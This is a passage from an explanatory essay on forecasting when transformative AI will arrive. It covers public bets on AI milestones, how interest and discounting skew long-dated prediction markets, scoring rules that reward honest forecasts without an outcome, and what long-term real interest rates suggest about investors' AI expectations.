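Two people accepted. One bet $500 against Barnett's $500 that two or more of these events would happen by the start of 2026. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, bet $1,500 against $500 that they would happen by the start of 2030. To expect a profit, the first had to put the chance above 50%, and Helm-Burger had to put it above 75%. As a critic pointed out, a person could believe the original claim of 30% and refuse both bets. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because he thought his chance of winning was better than one in four.

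Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline, and both paid. Barnett was embarrassed by how little he had known about his own milestones. When he finally downloaded MATH, he estimated that about 80% of its problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition. MMLU gives four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Continuing the existing trend in computing power would easily have met the second condition. Dishwashing was the only milestone he still thought he had judged correctly.

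A reader told Barnett that he should now accept the original claim, since the bet had failed to refute it. Barnett declined, because failing to refute a claim doesn't establish it and he thought AI could pass all these tests long before it changed the world. But he did revise his own forecasts over two years. His median for when AI would score very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for when it would radically transform human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he leaned towards expecting transformative AI before 2039, assuming that his basic picture was right and that no deliberate delay or unrelated disaster intervened.

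Few people accepted such favourable terms, which led some readers to wonder whether those with short timelines really believed their own forecasts. The lack of takers is doubtful evidence of that, because someone who expects AI to upend the world by 2030 has little use for $500 afterwards, and most people knew no better than Barnett how easy the benchmarks were.

### An exam and a panel of judges

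Barnett and Caplan made a bet after ChatGPT earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett has until 30 January 2029 to choose an AI to sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Barnett paid his own $500 in January 2023, so Caplan need not worry about default. Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, can replace an exam that he finds flawed or unfairly graded.

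Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on and scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan at first suspected that his blog had entered GPT-4's training data. He then gave it a midterm from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. The bet formally runs until 2029, but Caplan already called GPT-4 "the real deal".

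Caplan's original argument was that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. An exam can't test that, and one reader doubted that passing it showed any skill an employer would pay for. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky comes closer to testing the argument. As described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan will be the judge. This question matters much more to a dispute about timelines than the exam does, but it could take 15 years longer to resolve.

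Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to make a nearer date more informative by choosing harder tasks. Their December 2024 post, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten. Some are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others require expertise, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases or 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The most difficult include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, using modest resources for each task (say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks).

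Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs to be at least 91% confident of winning. Marcus only has to think Brundage's chance is below 91%, which explains why the two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Both men have promised to donate their full stakes to charity whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose who receives his donation, a fairly mild penalty for overclaiming.

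The bet is still open. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but observers could learn much less from a win for Marcus. He would win if AI failed only at books, screenplays and discoveries, even if it could already do most office work. A panel will also have to decide what Pulitzer calibre means. The two men have amended the terms for obituaries and for mathematical proofs, and a reader objected that three of the tasks verge on superintelligence.

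### Why distant market prices mislead

A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that even someone sure to win the 2030 bet would earn only 33% in eight years. That is 3.7% a year, less than he expected from an index fund. Moll's bet requires no deposit, so the parties can keep their money invested, but each has to trust the others to pay in 2034. Traders on prediction markets are strangers, so these markets usually collect the money in advance.

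On such a market, a Yes share pays $1 if an event happens and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. If Yes costs *q*, No costs 1 − q, and people read *q* as the probability. Suppose the event is *T* years away, has a true probability *p*, and traders can earn *r* a year elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in *T* years is worth exp(−rT) now, so buying Yes is worthwhile only if

q < p exp(−rT)

and buying No is worthwhile only if 1 − q < (1 − p) exp(−rT), or

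q > 1 − (1 − p) exp(−rT)

A trader who knows the true probability does better to stay out of the market when the price is between two limits. If the probability is 5%, the market resolves in ten years and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, the discount factor is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. The lower limit is then 0.05 × 0.67, or about 3%, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.95 × 0.67, or about 36%. If enthusiasts push the price to 30%, nobody has a financial reason to correct it.

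The band is always 1 − exp(−rT) wide, which is 33 points here, but for an unlikely event nearly all of it lies above the true probability. Prices on distant, improbable events can therefore be much too high but only slightly too low. Being able to sell early doesn't remove the problem, because a trader who buys No at the upper limit can expect to make 4% a year as the date approaches and the limit falls, which is no more than the money would earn elsewhere.

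If the exchange invests the stakes and pays the interest to the winners, traders lose only the difference between *r* and the rate they receive. The table shows the prices that can persist when the true probability is 5% and traders could earn 4% elsewhere.

| Years to resolution | No interest | 3% interest | 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% to 8.7% | 5.0% to 5.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.1% to 22% | 4.8% to 9.6% | 5% |
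| 10 | 3.4% to 36% | 4.5% to 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 2.2% to 57% | 4.1% to 22% | 5% |

Even a small shortfall in interest matters over 20 years.

Traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, faced this problem soon after a market on the Olympiad bet opened there in 2022. One of them pushed the price of an AI gold from 58% down to 40%. He thought the trade was "a steal on the merits" but expected it to tie up his money for years. A reply listed possible remedies: interest-free loans on small bets, loans secured on long-term ones, a fee on idle balances, and side markets on what the price would be a few months later. In the later discussion under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader said he lost little by waiting because of loans.

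Two other play-money prices look more clearly wrong. In February 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning their 2026 bet, more than a year after both had conceded. They also gave Caplan a 7% chance of beating Barnett on the exams. A trader certain that Caplan would lose could have bought No for 93 and received 100 four years later, a return of 1.8% a year. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a price of up to 15% could have persisted even if he had no chance. Having play money tied up until the market resolves is a weaker explanation for the 8%, because that market had less than a year to run and the same calculation gives a maximum price of only about 4%. Perhaps traders expected higher returns on their play money elsewhere, or thought the market might follow the literal milestones instead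 of the concessions.

The Olympiad market shows that a price also reflects traders' guesses about how the judge will rule. Traders argued over whether a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said that only the 2025 contest mattered. The price had reached 85%, but it stood at 45% a week before OpenAI's announcement and jumped to 93% after it. Still, the trader who thought 58% absurdly high in 2022 was further from the outcome than the people he was betting against. A few play-money prices can't show how large the bias is on real-money exchanges, but they do show that traders notice the cost of waiting and sometimes stop correcting prices because of it.

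Interest can't repair a market on catastrophe or abundance. Even if deposits earn the full market rate, the price settles where the stakes match the value of the winnings, which is

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

with *m* the value of a dollar if the event happens, as in Moll's bet. If explosive growth has a 20% chance and would halve the value of a dollar, Yes shares will sell for 11 cents. For human extinction *m* is zero, and the price will be zero whatever the traders believe.

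## Paying for honest forecasts without an outcome

A market on human extinction can't pay its winners, and a market on transformative AI may pay them decades late. An organiser can instead pay forecasters within the week by comparing each person's report with other people's rather than with the outcome. Economists and computer scientists have designed several such payment rules. Under certain assumptions, people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really think.

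Simply paying people to agree doesn't ensure honest forecasts. Suppose everyone starts from a prior of 20% that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 and then studies some evidence of their own. If AI will arrive by then, each person has a 60% chance of finding evidence that points to an early date. If it won't, the chance is 10%. Anna's evidence points early, which raises her forecast to 60%. An organiser asks everyone whether their evidence points "early" or "late" and pays a dollar to anyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Given Anna's forecast, the probability that the colleague has early evidence is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. If the colleague answers honestly, Anna is more likely to get the dollar by answering "late", so the payment rewards her for misreporting her evidence.

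### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy they called peer prediction. The organiser treats Anna's answer as a forecast of her colleague's answer and scores it with a proper scoring rule. If she answers "early", the organiser enters a 40% chance that the colleague will also answer "early". If she answers "late", the organiser enters 15%, the chance that someone with late evidence would give. The table shows Anna's and Ben's expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

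| | Answers "early" | Answers "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, with early evidence | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Ben, with late evidence | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Both do best by telling the truth, provided they expect the colleague to do the same. Anna is no longer penalised for holding a minority view, because the organiser has already allowed for how rare early evidence is.

To make that allowance, the organiser must know the prior and how often each kind of evidence turns up. A company that collects thousands of restaurant reviews might estimate these from past data, but nobody has such data for transformative AI. If the organiser gets the numbers wrong, forecasters may earn more by misreporting what they believe.

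People can also do better by ignoring their evidence together. If everyone in the example is honest, the average score is 0.15. If everyone answers "late" whatever they found, the colleague never answers "early", and each person scores 0.15² ≈ 0.02. They don't have to conspire, since anyone who expects the others to answer "late" should do the same. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes such empty agreement as a persistent difficulty for the whole field, and notes that experiments with these rules have had mixed results. The most common solution is to ask many similar questions and reward people whose answers vary together across questions, so that someone who always answers "late" earns less. That requires many similar questions, and the arrival of transformative AI is a single one.

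### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works even if the organiser doesn't know the prior. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For someone who gives answer *a*, the score is

S = ln(xₐ / yₐ) + w Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

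Here *xⱼ* is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *pⱼ* is this person's prediction of that share, and *yₐ* is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for answer *a*. The first term scores the answer, and the second scores the prediction, reaching its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right. The organiser chooses the weight *w*.

Suppose a large group answers Anna and Ben's question. People with early evidence predict that 40% will answer "early", and people with late evidence predict 15%. If AI will arrive by 2040, 60% will answer "early". The geometric mean of the group's predictions is then 27%, so the answer "early" scores ln(0.60/0.27) = 0.80. The same calculation gives the other scores.

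| Share who answer "early" | Score for "early" | Score for "late" |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, if AI will arrive by 2040 | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 10%, if it won't | −0.50 | 0.09 |

Anna doesn't know which row she is in, but she gives the top one a 60% chance. She can expect a score of 0.28 if she answers "early" and −0.29 if she answers "late". Ben gives the top row a 10% chance, so he can expect −0.37 for "early" and 0.03 for "late". Both can therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly. An answer can also score well without a majority. If a third of a smaller group had answered "early", that answer would still have scored 0.47, because the group's predictions would have averaged only 21%.

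This works because a person's own evidence is a clue to what others have seen. Anna thinks early evidence is more common than Ben does, so she expects the group to underestimate how common it is. Prelec's proof requires a common prior, a large group and people who update correctly. Later researchers have produced versions for small groups.

The incentive to be honest weakens when forecasters already know how others will answer. If everyone has read a recent poll in which 20% answered "early", they will all predict 20%. If the poll is accurate, "early" scores ln(0.20/0.20) = 0, "late" also scores 0, and nobody earns more by being honest. People who forecast AI timelines survey each other constantly, so they may already be able to predict each other's answers almost this well.

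The rule can also penalize people who know something that others don't. Suppose 2% of a group have seen an unreleased AI system and answer "early", while everyone else thinks the field is full of enthusiasts and predicts that 10% will answer "early". That answer scores ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.61. In Prelec's model, people who had seen the system would expect others to have seen similar evidence, but employees of an AI company know that outsiders haven't seen it. If they also know what the others will predict, they can score higher by answering "late".

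### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters can struggle to see why a logarithm of surprise should reward honesty. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that is much easier to explain. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If all the teams expect the others to try to be accurate, the natural answer to choose is the most accurate one they can find.

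But forecasters can also agree on a less careful answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, each of these answers is stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change theirs. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one diligent person and making sure everyone knows that person is in the group, though not necessarily who it is. The others then have to work out what a diligent person would find. This assumes that diligent people would all find the same thing, but diligent people have produced AI timelines decades apart.

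In the researchers' mathematical model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize. If *a* is the weight on truth, *b* the weight on the prize, *t* the forecaster's own estimate and *m* the forecast she expects from the others, her best report is

f = (a t + b m) / (a + b)

If everyone receives unbiased evidence and has no other reason to favour one answer, a forecaster expects the others' average, *m*, to equal her own estimate, *t*, so she reports what she believes. But suppose Anna's estimate is 60% and she knows that the other team are sceptics who will say 10%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she should report 15%.

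Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and reply that people with strong records have no reason to assume that their peers are biased. They have a similar answer for private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read the article may as well use it. But if each person's chance is 1%, as it might be for a secret inside an AI company, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. The researchers suggest keeping team membership anonymous or adding more teams to prevent friends on different teams from coordinating their answers.

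An experiment in June 2021 tested the rule on ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil, all of which resolved at the end of that month. It randomly divided 1,284 members of the public into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third was eligible for prizes awarded at random. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

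| Basis for the prize | Error of the median forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Accuracy (superforecasters only) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, reciprocal scoring did practically as well as ordinary scoring. On the second, which also used the forecasters' estimates of how high or low the result might be, it achieved about two thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement over the random draw, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). So the prize made people more careful, but it seems to have done less to help them express uncertainty.

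The experiment was easier than a real forecast of transformative AI, partly because the superforecasters whom participants had to predict were competing for prizes based on what happened at the end of June. Participants could therefore assume that the superforecasters were trying to guess the truth. With a question about 2100, the panel would have no such prize, and its members would also be guessing one another's answers. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, but the rule paid them to converge, so this is weak evidence that they were right.

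In their March 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring for questions too distant to score in the usual way, but said any gains might be limited to the next one to five years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which opened three months later, asked participants to give their own forecasts and, separately, to predict other people's. Separating the two was wise. If participants had given only one number and been paid for matching others, someone who thought human extinction from AI had a 10% chance would have had to answer 3% to match the experts or 0.38% to match the superforecasters. With separate questions she can say 10%, but the prize then rewards only her knowledge of the other participants.

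### Markets that end at random

Srinivasan and colleagues try to make the target a better substitute for the truth. In their self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. If it is *r*, a forecaster who moved the market from *q₀* to *q* receives

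r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the market stands at the prior of 20% and Anna moves it to 60%. If Ben comes next and believes her, he combines her evidence with his own and reports 40%. If the market stopped there and the organiser scored Anna against Ben's report, she would earn 0.02. If Ben had reported 60%, she would have earned 0.38, and if he had reported 10%, she would have lost 0.51.

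Anna expects to earn the most by reporting the average of the values she thinks the last report might take. If later forecasters are honest and believe her, that average is her own forecast of 60%, since a rational person can't predict which way further evidence will move her estimate.

The difficulty is that a forecaster can influence the person whose report determines her score. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence will lead her to a forecast of either 49% or 99%. The only other forecaster has evidence that makes almost no difference. If the first forecaster arrives at 49% and reports it honestly, she scores −0.693, where zero is perfect, before the adjustment for the previous report. If she falsely reports 99% instead, the other forecaster believes her and reports about 99% as well, which raises her score to −0.055.

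The remedy is to put enough people between each forecaster and the last one. The market pays the final *k* forecasters a flat fee and scores only those who came before them. Because the ending is random, nobody knows in advance who will get the fee. By the time the last forecaster reports, evidence from *k* other people should have outweighed any lie. Let Δ be the gap between what Anna believes and what she expects the last forecaster to believe. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it can't be larger than

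|Δ| ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the probability of the least likely piece of evidence, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence expected if the event will happen is to the evidence expected if it won't. For Anna and Ben, η is 0.1 and 1 − δ is √(0.6 × 0.1) + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.845. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point requires *k* = 33. If the evidence were weaker, pointing early 55% of the time when AI is near and 45% when it isn't, *k* would have to be 461. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer people may be enough in practice.

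An organiser who wants to score about 50 forecasters and pay the last 33 only the flat fee would stop the market with probability 1/83 after each report. Each forecaster would then have about a one in three chance of being among those last 33.

This market handles empty agreement better than simple peer prediction does. If everybody repeats the previous number, the scored forecasters earn nothing, apart from a possible gain for whoever set the number. People could still settle into repeating each other, but they would expect to earn more if they were all honest. However, in a variant that scores each forecaster against someone a fixed number of places later, people could earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100%. This is one reason Srinivasan and colleagues prefer scoring against a single last report.

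The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and share a prior, and that all of this is common knowledge. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the outcome. For AI timelines, independence may be even harder to satisfy than the common prior, because most forecasters read the same METR results and company announcements. Thirty-three people who have studied the same graph don't provide 33 independent pieces of evidence, and they could repeat an early mistake through to the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

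### Letting the evidence decide

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a market that can settle a question by counting evidence instead of opinions. Traders may submit forecasts, evidence or both. In its running example, traders bet on which language model is better at some task and submit test questions with correct answers. The paper doesn't discuss AI timelines.

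The market closes when it has collected *K* pieces of evidence. Each piece either supports an alternative or doesn't, so in the example a test question supports every model that answers it correctly. If θᵢ is the share of the evidence that supports alternative *i*, the market draws the winner at random, with probabilities

P(i) = exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(θⱼ/τ)

Raising the temperature τ makes the draw more random, from nearly always selecting the best-supported alternative to giving all the alternatives almost the same chance.

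Traders who submit evidence earn money through the market's liquidity, β, a number that sets how much is at stake on each forecast. It falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises. A trader who moves the forecast for the winning alternative from *q₀* to *q*, and whose evidence lowers liquidity from β₀ to β₁, receives

β₁ ln q − β₀ ln q₀

Suppose a market gives two models a 50% chance each, and a trader doesn't change the forecast but submits a good test question that lowers β from 100 to 95. He receives 95 ln 0.5 − 100 ln 0.5 = 3.47 whichever model wins. If the market had favoured one model by 90% to 10%, his expected payment would have been only 1.63, because evidence is worth more when people are uncertain. The organiser's total loss can't exceed the initial β times the logarithm of the number of alternatives, or 69 here.

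Traders might hold back evidence that would hurt their bets. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who owns *M* of the *K* pieces can change the probabilities of the draw by at most M/(τK) in total across all alternatives. The organiser can therefore make the gain from withholding as small as they like by raising the temperature τ. Honesty is approximately optimal in this sense, whatever the other traders do. If an outside event settles the market instead, traders can't affect the result and full honesty is strictly best.

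The guarantee has a drawback. In the following table, one model has answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, the other has answered 50 correctly, and one trader owns ten of the questions.

| Temperature | Chance that the better model wins | Most that withholding could move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 50 points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 points |
| 10 | 50.5% | 0.5 points |

Once the trader has almost no reason to cheat, the draw is almost a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues answer that the organiser can ignore the draw and look at which model answered more questions. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it means the market's forecasts are no longer much use for judging which model is better.

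Honesty here doesn't depend on a common prior, because the draw is a real event that traders can forecast, but it does require genuine evidence. A language model would screen each submission for errors, duplicates and irrelevance, and traders could stake money to challenge its decisions. Hossain and colleagues decided against peer prediction for the screening because the peers would be traders with their own bets. They acknowledge that the screening model is a central point of failure. They also assume that evidence costs nothing to find.

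The counting rule is the main obstacle to applying this method to timelines. Test questions have correct answers, but people who agree that METR's time horizon has doubled still disagree about whether this supports an early date. Counting also rewards whoever submits more items, which would encourage the one-sided collecting of examples that Erdil complained about. The screening model would have to determine what each item meant and how much of it was new, so it would be making the forecast itself.

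### What the payments can do for AI timelines

The Bayesian truth serum and the self-resolving market require participants to share a common prior, and reciprocal scoring requires teams that expect each other to reach the same answer. But much of the disagreement about AI seems to come from different priors. If an organiser had paid the concerned participants and the sceptics in the 2023 debate to match each other's forecasts, participants could have reported the other side's number without believing it. An onlooker might then have mistaken the sudden agreement for persuasion.

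Under any of these rules, forecasters who share an error would earn as much as if they had been right. For example, if they all overestimate how much benchmarks reveal about useful work, their reports will still match. A published median makes this more likely because it gives everyone an obvious number to aim for.

The rules are more useful for finding out what people think. Most surveys of AI researchers pay nothing for careful answers, and the 2021 experiment suggests that even a small prize based on other people's forecasts makes respondents more accurate. Organisers could also use reciprocal scoring to measure whether the two camps understand each other. In 2023 participants only had to list their opponents' main arguments. Organisers could instead ask them to predict how opponents would change their forecasts after a particular benchmark result. This would be harder, and organisers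 could score the predictions as soon as the opponents answered.

Reciprocal scoring can also be used for questions that no bet could settle, such as how long a ban on very large training runs would delay AGI if the ban started today. Nobody will ever observe the delay, because the world will either have the ban or not. Forecasters can still estimate it, and a payment gives them some reason to be careful.

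A self-resolving market could come closer to testing a timeline if it ran slowly. Suppose the organiser admitted one forecaster a month and kept the stopping probability at 1/83. The market would last about seven years on average, and the last forecaster would know what AI had achieved by then as well as what earlier forecasters had said. Anna would have to predict how the evidence will look to a well-informed person in 2033. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final reports to make payments less erratic, which would also reduce the risk that a single enthusiast or sceptic decides everyone's pay. But forecasters would wait years for their money, and if the two camps still read the same evidence differently in 2033, the result would depend on which camp the organiser had invited to report last.

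## What long-term interest rates say about expected AI

Investors already hold trillions of dollars in bonds that run for 30 years or more, so nobody has to set up a new market. An inflation-linked government bond pays a fixed amount of purchasing power on a future date. Its yield is the yearly return implied by its price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Because inflation doesn't erode the payment, this yield is a real interest rate, the yearly return on lending after inflation.

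In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that these yields reflect what investors expect from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, because the extra money will matter little to them by then. People who expect AI to kill them have even less reason to save. If investors took either prospect seriously, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates.

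But real rates were low. The US 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or bond prices were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (November 2023, revised June 2026) develops the argument. Its definition of transformative AI is narrower than most, covering only AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or wipes out humanity. AI that only doubled growth would not qualify.

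### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a bond pays one basket of goods a year from now. Three things determine how much a buyer will pay for it today. People are impatient, so they value next year's basket at exp(−ρ) times today's. They may also die before the bond pays, and if the yearly extinction risk is δ, they survive with probability exp(−δ). Finally, they may be richer by then, which makes an extra basket less valuable to them. If consumption grows by *g* (in logarithms), an extra basket is worth exp(−γ*g*) times as much as it would be without growth, where γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra basket if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

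Economists call the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state the stochastic discount factor. It is zero if everybody is dead in that state and close to zero if they have all they want. The price of a safe bond is simply the average of this factor over all possible futures, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* If log growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average gives a yield of

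r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

The last term is there because people who are unsure about the future save more in case it turns out badly, which lowers rates.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and normal growth at 1.8%. Without extinction risk or uncertainty, the real rate is then 2.8%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. No real rate in their data is above 5%.

Uncertainty about growth barely affects interest rates in ordinary times. If growth varies by two points from year to year, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.02 points at γ = 1. But if AI raised that variation to ten points and γ were 2, the term would lower the rate by two points. A disaster that destroyed people's wealth but left them alive would also encourage saving. So investors who expect AI to bring upheaval, rather than riches or extinction, might push rates down.

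### What a 20% chance does to a yield

An investor who thinks AI might arrive can't put her average growth forecast into the formula, because a 20% chance of an explosion looks nothing like a bell curve. She has to go back to averaging over futures. Let *m* again be the value of a dollar if an event happens, compared with its value if it doesn't, as in the bet between Moll and MacAskill. If the event has probability *p* of happening before the bond matures in *T* years, the bond is worth 1 − p + pm times what it would otherwise be worth. Its yield is higher by

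−ln(1 − p + pm) / T

If extinction occurs, *m* is zero. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years therefore lowers the bond's value by a fifth and raises its yield by −ln(0.8)/30, or 0.74 percentage points.

Now suppose that nobody fears extinction, but there is a 20% chance that growth will run 28 points above normal for the last 20 of those 30 years. People would end up about 270 times richer than otherwise, so with γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth exp(−5.6), or 0.4%, as much to them. The yield again rises by 0.74 points, so the yield alone cannot show whether investors see a chance of extinction or a chance of much faster growth.

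The onlooker also couldn't tell how big a boom the optimist expected. If growth ran only ten points above normal, the yield would still rise by 0.63 points. A 20% chance of 28 extra points for two thirds of the period adds 3.7 points to expected yearly growth, but most of that doesn't reach the yield, because the extra growth occurs in futures where money has lost almost all its value.

Chow and colleagues calculated how much various timelines should add to the 30-year real rate. They assumed that AI, if it arrived, would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30%.

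| Chance of transformative AI, as of January 2023 | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The chance of extinction had little effect on the modelled interest rate. With Cotra's dates, raising the chance from 0% to 100% increased the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

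The calculation is most useful for ruling out confident short timelines. If investors shared Anna's 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and money were nearly worthless afterwards, a real bond maturing in 14 years would yield 6.5 percentage points more than it would without AI. With Ben's 10%, the difference would be only 0.75 points. A 6.5-point increase would be obvious, but many other factors could produce or hide one of 0.75 points.

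By 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). To turn this into a probability, an investor has to guess what the rate would have been without AI. The table shows how much the probability depends on that guess, again with *m* at zero.

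| Assumed 30-year rate without AI | Implied chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 20% |
| 1.6% (end of 2022) | 29% |
| 0.7% (average for 2022) | 46% |

All of these guesses are defensible, so the yield is consistent with both no chance of transformative AI and a nearly even chance of it within 30 years. Without AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, which is above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity. In the interview, Halperin said that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates. He offered the argument only as a gut check on the most extreme forecasts.

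### How well growth explains past rates

Expected growth differs between countries and changes over time, so economists can check whether real interest rates follow it. Chow and colleagues used ten-year growth and inflation forecasts that Consensus Economics, a survey firm, had collected from professional forecasters in 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of expected growth, and expected growth accounted for 21% to 27% of the variation in rates.

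Most countries don't issue such bonds, so the researchers built a larger sample by subtracting expected inflation from the yields of ordinary bonds and adjusting for the risk of default. In this sample, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate only 0.19 points higher, and expected growth explained 1% of the variation in rates. The researchers attribute this weak relationship to noisy measurement, especially in emerging markets, and put more trust in changes over time. When a country's expected growth rose by one point, its real rate rose by 0.53 points on average across their estimates, but growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates.

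The slope of this relationship is an estimate of γ. If γ is 0.53, the 20% chance of a boom would raise the 30-year yield by 0.70 points instead of 0.74, so the exact slope matters less than the share of variation in interest rates that growth doesn't explain. Chow and colleagues answer that 30% growth would outweigh everything else. That is plausible if the market is sure of such growth, but it doesn't help anyone detect a 20% chance of it. Their data also contain nothing close to 30% growth, so the relationship might not hold at that level.

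Earlier studies often found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi note that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation or both. Shorter-term rates can hide the long-run relationship because a central bank that raises rates can slow growth for a year or two. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper still finds that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth across countries.

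There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how the risk of extinction affects real interest rates, so they looked at people who learned how long they were likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a patient has far better reason to believe a diagnosis than an investor has to believe a forecast of extinction. And when only some people save less, other people's savings are still available to lend, so these cases don't show how interest rates would respond if everyone expected extinction.

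Long-term rates also move for reasons other than expected AI. Ageing populations and longer retirements change how much people save. In 2022 the US 30-year real rate rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. That rise is nearly three times the effect of a 20% chance of extinction. Halperin thought that borrowing by AI companies, such as a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to build data centres, was probably already raising rates. A company can borrow that much because it expects good profits, even if nobody expects 30% growth.

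### When growth doesn't make money less valuable

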